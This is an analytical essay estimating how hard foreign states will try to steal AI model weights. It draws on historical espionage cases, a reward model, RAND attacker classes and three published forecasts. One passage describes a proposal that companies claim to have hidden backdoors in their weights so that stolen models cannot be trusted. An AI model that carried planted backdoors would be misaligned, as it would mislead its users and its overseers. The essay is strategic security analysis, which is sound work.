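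Three years without a public case have lowered the estimate by only six percentage points. If spies had an 80% chance of becoming publicly known within three years, the same absence of cases would have lowered it to about 17%. The 20% chance used for the estimate is rough. The table omits spies who were never caught, so it overstates the historical rate, but computer logs could expose spies faster today.

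The same calculation gives no support to people who treat silence as a sign of very skilled spies. Silence lowers a starting estimate of 5% to about 4%. It can leave a high estimate nearly unchanged, but it cannot raise a low one, so anyone who thinks spies are everywhere needs other evidence. The Soviet files revealed spies whom the public had never suspected, but also years in which the KGB badly wanted American atomic secrets and recruited almost nobody who could supply them.

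## How far can the comparison support an estimate, and which other cases should join it?

The Manhattan Project gives good reason to expect espionage pressure to rise as a target's value becomes clear, but it is a poor guide to how fast or how far that pressure will rise. Other cases, mostly from peacetime industry, provide some of the missing numbers. A forecast also depends heavily on how much time a theft would save the attacker and what that time is worth, but forecasters rarely state these assumptions.

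### What one famous success leaves out

People remember the Soviet atomic spies because they succeeded. Suppose intelligence services targeted 20 secret projects and obtained useful secrets from five, and three of those five became famous. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think that spies always succeed, although they failed at 15 of the 20 projects.

Germany and Japan were at war with the United States and had at least as much reason as the Soviet Union to fear an American bomb, yet historians know of no German or Japanese spy inside the Manhattan Project. A forecaster in 1942 who reasoned only from the bomb's value would probably have named Germany as the main threat. The Soviet Union, unlike Germany, had sympathisers among the scientists.

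A better reference class would be whole espionage programmes, including their failures. Outsiders rarely see the records of a whole programme, because they come out only when someone betrays it or the government behind it collapses. Both happened in the last decade of the Cold War.

### The KGB's shopping list

In 1970 the Soviet Union created a KGB unit, Directorate T, to collect Western science and technology. Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who assessed what the unit obtained, later volunteered to spy for France, which code-named him Farewell. Weiss recounts in *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov photographed 4,000 KGB documents. They named more than 200 of the unit's officers at ten KGB stations in the West. By comparison, the KGB's atomic plan of 1943 named one officer each for Britain and the United States.

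Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent out an American government white paper with fuller figures on the Soviet effort (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, 1985). According to the white paper, a Soviet commission that oversaw arms production gathered requests for Western technology from 12 industries. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year and set aside about half a billion roubles for them, or $1.4 billion at 1980 prices.

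The requests could carry a priority code, a spending limit and the name of the agency responsible. They come closer to a direct measure of attacker priority than anything in the Manhattan Project evidence. But the spending limits alone are an unreliable guide to priority. Memory parts for a cruise missile computer, marked "most critical", had a limit of 170,000 roubles, while a commercial machine for testing memory chips had a limit of 4.5 million.

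Soviet collectors met about a third of the requests each year, and the rest stayed on the list. Weiss puts the success rate of the KGB's unit much higher, at two-thirds to three-quarters. The two figures may be compatible, because collectors who meet a third of the outstanding requests each year will have met 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, after three years. The figures may also cover different agencies.

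The number of requests grew by about 15% a year, which would double it in five years. Applying that rate to AI companies would be risky, because it describes demand for thousands of items across a whole arms industry, and a single company could rise from the bottom of such a list to the top in a year. The defence secretary also released the white paper for a political purpose, to alert contractors and allies to the threat, which was a reason to stress the danger in it.

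The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved them about five years of development. The usual saving was smaller, up to two years for weapons already in advanced research. Despite thousands of successful thefts, the Soviet Union was still 15 years behind in computers and microelectronics, according to a former Soviet science adviser cited by Weiss. The KGB never obtained a supercomputer design.

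Vetrov's documents also gave the CIA a list of what the KGB still wanted. With help from American firms, the CIA supplied altered versions of those items, including faulty computer chips and flawed turbines. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources.

This programme is a closer match for AI than the atomic case in two respects. The Soviet Union was a rival in peacetime, and it spied on many competing firms. But friendlier relations still helped it spy. Weiss reports that about a third of a 100-member Soviet farming delegation to the United States were known or suspected intelligence officers.

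### What was the spying worth to East Germany?

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ran informants in West German industry, and records of what they sent home survived the collapse of the state. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, compared this flow of information from 1970 to 1989 with productivity in each sector of the two economies. They estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

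This gain was real but modest. The think tank ITIF (2020), summarising an earlier version of the study, put West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's, so East Germany was still far behind after two decades of industrial espionage. Based on that figure, the ratio without spying would have been about 4.2.

The espionage was also very cheap. The earlier version estimated that an €11 million programme produced gains of more than 500 times its cost. A government that saw such returns would have strong reason to continue, but doubling the budget would not have doubled the gains, because most of them came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. ITIF (2022), summarizing the later version, reports that a one standard deviation increase in the flow of stolen information narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points. That is an average effect, so it is a poor guide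 to the value of any one document.

Glitz and Meyersson found larger gains in sectors that were already close to the West German level. This matters for China, whose AI companies are close behind the American leaders. A close follower can make better use of a stolen secret than a distant follower can, although the secret also saves it less time.

### Khan's customers and China's industrial spies

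A. Q. Khan, the engineer who took centrifuge designs from a Dutch firm to Pakistan, volunteered his help in a letter to Pakistan's prime minister in 1974, after India tested a nuclear device that May. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. It then took the country roughly a decade to become able to build a bomb, because it first had to build an enrichment plant.

Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which therefore didn't have to steal it from a Dutch company themselves. If one government steals model weights, others may likewise get them from the thief, so more countries can benefit from theft than attempt it.

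Recent Chinese cases involve the attacker that most worries AI companies. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant reported that one group, which it identified as a Chinese army unit, had broken into 141 organisations since 2006. The group took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one victim over ten months. At that rate, a 2-terabyte weights file would take about three months to steal.

China's Ministry of State Security has also sent officers after industrial secrets in person. One of them, Xu Yanjun, cultivated a GE Aviation engineer who knew about the company's composite fan blades. He approached the engineer with an academic invitation and paid him to give a talk in Nanjing in 2017, without appealing to ideology. The company and the FBI then used the engineer to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. An American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

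Espionage pressure can also fall while the secrets keep their value. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by Chinese groups had been declining since mid-2014. It cited military reforms in China, public exposure and American threats as factors. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

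| Case | Closer to AI companies because | Still different because |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet technology collection, 1970s and 1980s | Peacetime rivals, many private firms | The Soviet Union was often a decade or more behind |
| East German industrial espionage | Measured results across a whole economy | Shared language and close family ties |
| A. Q. Khan | Civilian employer, nationalist motive | Pakistan had to build a large plant |
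| Chinese industrial espionage | Same likely attacker, remote theft | Most targets had less military value |

Only Khan's case involved technology close to the bomb in strategic value. The others are better evidence of ordinary industrial espionage, and they may understate what a state would do to get something it considered decisive. Investigators found the Chinese cases because something went wrong for the spies, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often such spying succeeds.

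### A simple model of the reward

An attacker gains from trying to steal a secret while

p × T × v > C + E

where p is the chance of success, T is the number of months the theft saves, and v is what each month is worth to the attacker. C is the cost of the operation. E is the expected penalty, the chance of getting caught multiplied by the harm that would follow.

Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet atomic program two to three years, which suggests a T (time saved) of about 30 months. If stealing a leading AI model saves six months, each month saved must be worth five times as much (30 ÷ 6) for a successful theft to be equally rewarding.

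The answer changes if the chances of success differ. Suppose the Soviet effort had a 50% chance of working when it began, for an expected saving of 15 months. The table shows how valuable a month saved on AI would need to be, relative to a month saved on the Soviet bomb.

| Chance that the AI theft succeeds | Expected months saved | Value needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 25 times |
| 25% | 1.5 | 10 times |
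| 50% | 3 | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.4 | 2.8 times |

A month of AI progress might be worth five or ten times as much as a month of progress towards the Soviet bomb, but this ratio, v, may not be constant. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if military capability increased extremely quickly. If it improved gradually, other states could keep up. On that reasoning, v could be small for years and then become enormous, so an average over the whole period would be of little use to a forecaster.

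Attackers can also steal again as models age. If five thefts each save six months on a different model, the total is 30 months, the same as the Soviet figure. With a 50% chance of success each time, an attacker would need about ten attempts. But defenders learn, and if each attempt is only 80% as likely to succeed as the one before, even an endless series would average only 2.5 successful thefts (0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.8)) and save 15 months. A stolen model may also help the thief build its own next model, so the next theft would save less time.

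### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between American and Chinese models is a natural starting point for estimating T, since a rival seven months behind could have a similar model of its own in about seven months. The research organisation Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Across that range, each month of T would have to be worth about two to seven and a half times as much as a month for the Soviet bomb.

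Estimates from 2026 are mostly lower. Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models, from any country, had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. The average gap was eight points on its capability index. In an analysis of models released since September 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier advanced 14 points a year. At that rate, eight points would take nearly seven months. The leading models may have been improving faster by 2026, which would shorten the lag in months without narrowing the gap in capability.

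Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further and said the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). The top American model led by 2.7% in March. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). An independent index ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Fable 5 and an OpenAI model.

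A T of four to seven months therefore seems reasonable for a model already on sale, and it would be higher for an unreleased one. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months and a rival needs seven months to match it after release, a thief who gets it on the first day saves ten months. Chinese companies might be further behind without any distillation and spying that has already happened, so the measured gap could understate what theft is worth.

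No single gap applies to all algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some give an advantage for only weeks, while others could stay valuable for years.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorts operations into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. A company with a vague worry about foreign spies can use these classes to decide what security it needs.

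| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers |
| 3 | Ten professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
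| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a handful of class 5. Forecasting attacker priority therefore means estimating whether a company will be among a state's top hundred or so targets, or among its top few.

RAND's classes measure the effort behind an attack, and a small effort can still succeed. The expansion the KGB planned in autumn 1945 came to about 30 people, including headquarters staff and students, which is less than a third of a class 4 team. The KGB's greatest asset in the Manhattan Project was Fuchs, an insider. RAND puts insiders in class 3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against criminal hacking groups. The class budgets also leave out the tools and networks a state has built up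 over decades, so the extra cost of one more attack can be well below the figure in the table.

The reward model gives a break-even point for each class of operation. If a theft saves six months and penalties are ignored, a $10 million operation with an assumed 10% chance of success pays off when a month is worth more than $10 million ÷ (0.1 × 6), or about $17 million. A $1 billion operation with an assumed 50% chance pays off when a month is worth more than $1,000 million ÷ (0.5 × 6), or about $333 million.

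Anthropic's prospectus reported revenue of about $3.7 billion a month. If a stolen model helped a rival win a tenth of that, the rival would take in about $370 million a month, before the cost of serving customers. That commercial value alone could come close to justifying a class 5 operation, even for a government with no interest in superintelligence.

An attacker would normally try the cheaper operation first. If a company reliably stops class 4 attacks, theft is worth the money only to attackers who value a month at more than $333 million, 20 times the earlier threshold. Most would give up, but the rest would have to spend far more. Better security can therefore reduce yield while increasing the espionage pressure from the most determined states.

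Penalties mainly discourage cheap operations. If an attacker has a 20% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost it $500 million in sanctions and lost trade, the expected penalty is $100 million. That raises the threshold for the cheap operation from $17 million to $183 million a month, but for the expensive one only from $333 million to $367 million.

Suppose the company can already stop class 4 attacks. Stopping class 5 would cost another $2 billion, including the cost of slower research, and would cut such an attack's chance of success from 50% to 5%. A theft would do $20 billion of harm. If q is the chance that a class 5 attack comes, the upgrade prevents q × 0.45 × $20 billion of expected harm, which exceeds its cost if q is above 22%. The company can therefore decide without a precise forecast, as long as it can judge whether q is above or below 22%.

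But if only $5 billion of the harm would fall on the company and the rest on the public, the upgrade is worth its cost to the company only when q is above 89%. A company and its government could agree about the espionage pressure and still want to defend against different classes of attacker.

### Three forecasts and what they assume

The three best-known positions on this question all hold that a leading state could probably steal from today's AI companies if it tried hard enough, but they differ over what to do about it.

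Aschenbrenner expects the full force of Chinese espionage once Beijing grasps what advanced AI can do. In *Situational Awareness* he cites a security expert who thought China could probably still steal the model weights if it made this its top priority, even if a private company ran a crash security programme. The expert thought that cutting the chance of theft below 10% would take something like a government project. Aschenbrenner thinks this protection is worth some delay, arguing that the United States would be better off with research at 90% of its current speed and its secrets intact than with faster research that everyone can steal.

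In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take nearly the opposite view, calling security against a superpower implausible. They argue that closing every route could take years, and that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers in most American AI companies. Removing them would send talented people abroad, and moving everyone else to an isolated site would make rivals more likely to sabotage the project. They would instead protect weights against terrorists and ideological insiders, because anyone could use public weights to make a biological weapon.

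They also see some benefit in spying between superpowers. In their theory, states deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, and they need intelligence to know when a project is close. One of their proposals resembles the CIA's faulty chips. Companies could announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have, so that a thief could never fully trust a stolen model.

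Their case against perfect security is convincing, but it doesn't follow that partial security against a superpower is a waste. In the reward model, anything that lowers p or raises C deters some attacks. Keeping weights from terrorists may also depend on keeping them from states, since a state could guard them badly or sell them, as Khan sold centrifuges.

The third position comes from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains its assumptions about theft. In the scenario, China is about six months behind until early 2027, when it steals the weights of the most advanced American model. The American government finds out within a month and helps the leading company improve its security. Raising security from level 3, which stops class 3 attackers, to level 5 takes about 12 months of top-priority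 work.

Dean defines each level as a 95% chance of withstanding the matching class of attacker for two months. If a state made six independent two-month attempts in a row, even level 5 would give only about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of withstanding them all, leaving about a 26% chance of theft within a year.

Some of the scenario can already be checked. In it, China starts merging its AI companies into a national project around mid-2026, but in September American agencies were still accusing six separate Chinese companies of distillation. The theft would be harder to check, since the public might not hear of it for years.

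| Input | *Situational Awareness* | *Superintelligence Strategy* | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When theft becomes a top priority | Once China grasps AI's value | Treats superpower spying as a fact already | By 2027 |
| Can the best security stop a superpower? | Mostly, with a government project | Not at an acceptable cost | Mostly, after about a year |
| Main cost of that security | Somewhat slower research | Lost talent and a risk of sabotage | Very few staff with access |
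| Worst result of a leak | China catches up or wins | Terrorists get the weights | A much closer race |

The sharpest disagreements are about p under the best possible security, what that security costs, and who would do the most harm with a stolen model. Better evidence about espionage pressure would settle only the first row of the table. For example, Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks's group could agree on how many Chinese officers were working against OpenAI and still recommend different defences.

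Of the three, only Dean bases a number on the Manhattan Project's spies. He assumes that 0.5% of the American staff with access to the most valuable secrets are compromised, which he calls roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the project's 1,000 most important employees. He expects the rate to peak at 1% in 2026, when about 2,000 people would have such access. That would mean 20 spies or coerced employees at one company.

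When the company later restricts access to 200 people, a rate of 0.5% gives a 63% chance that at least one is compromised, compared with 18% at the Los Alamos rate of about 0.1%. Dean based his forecast on a poll of security professionals as well as the historical rate.
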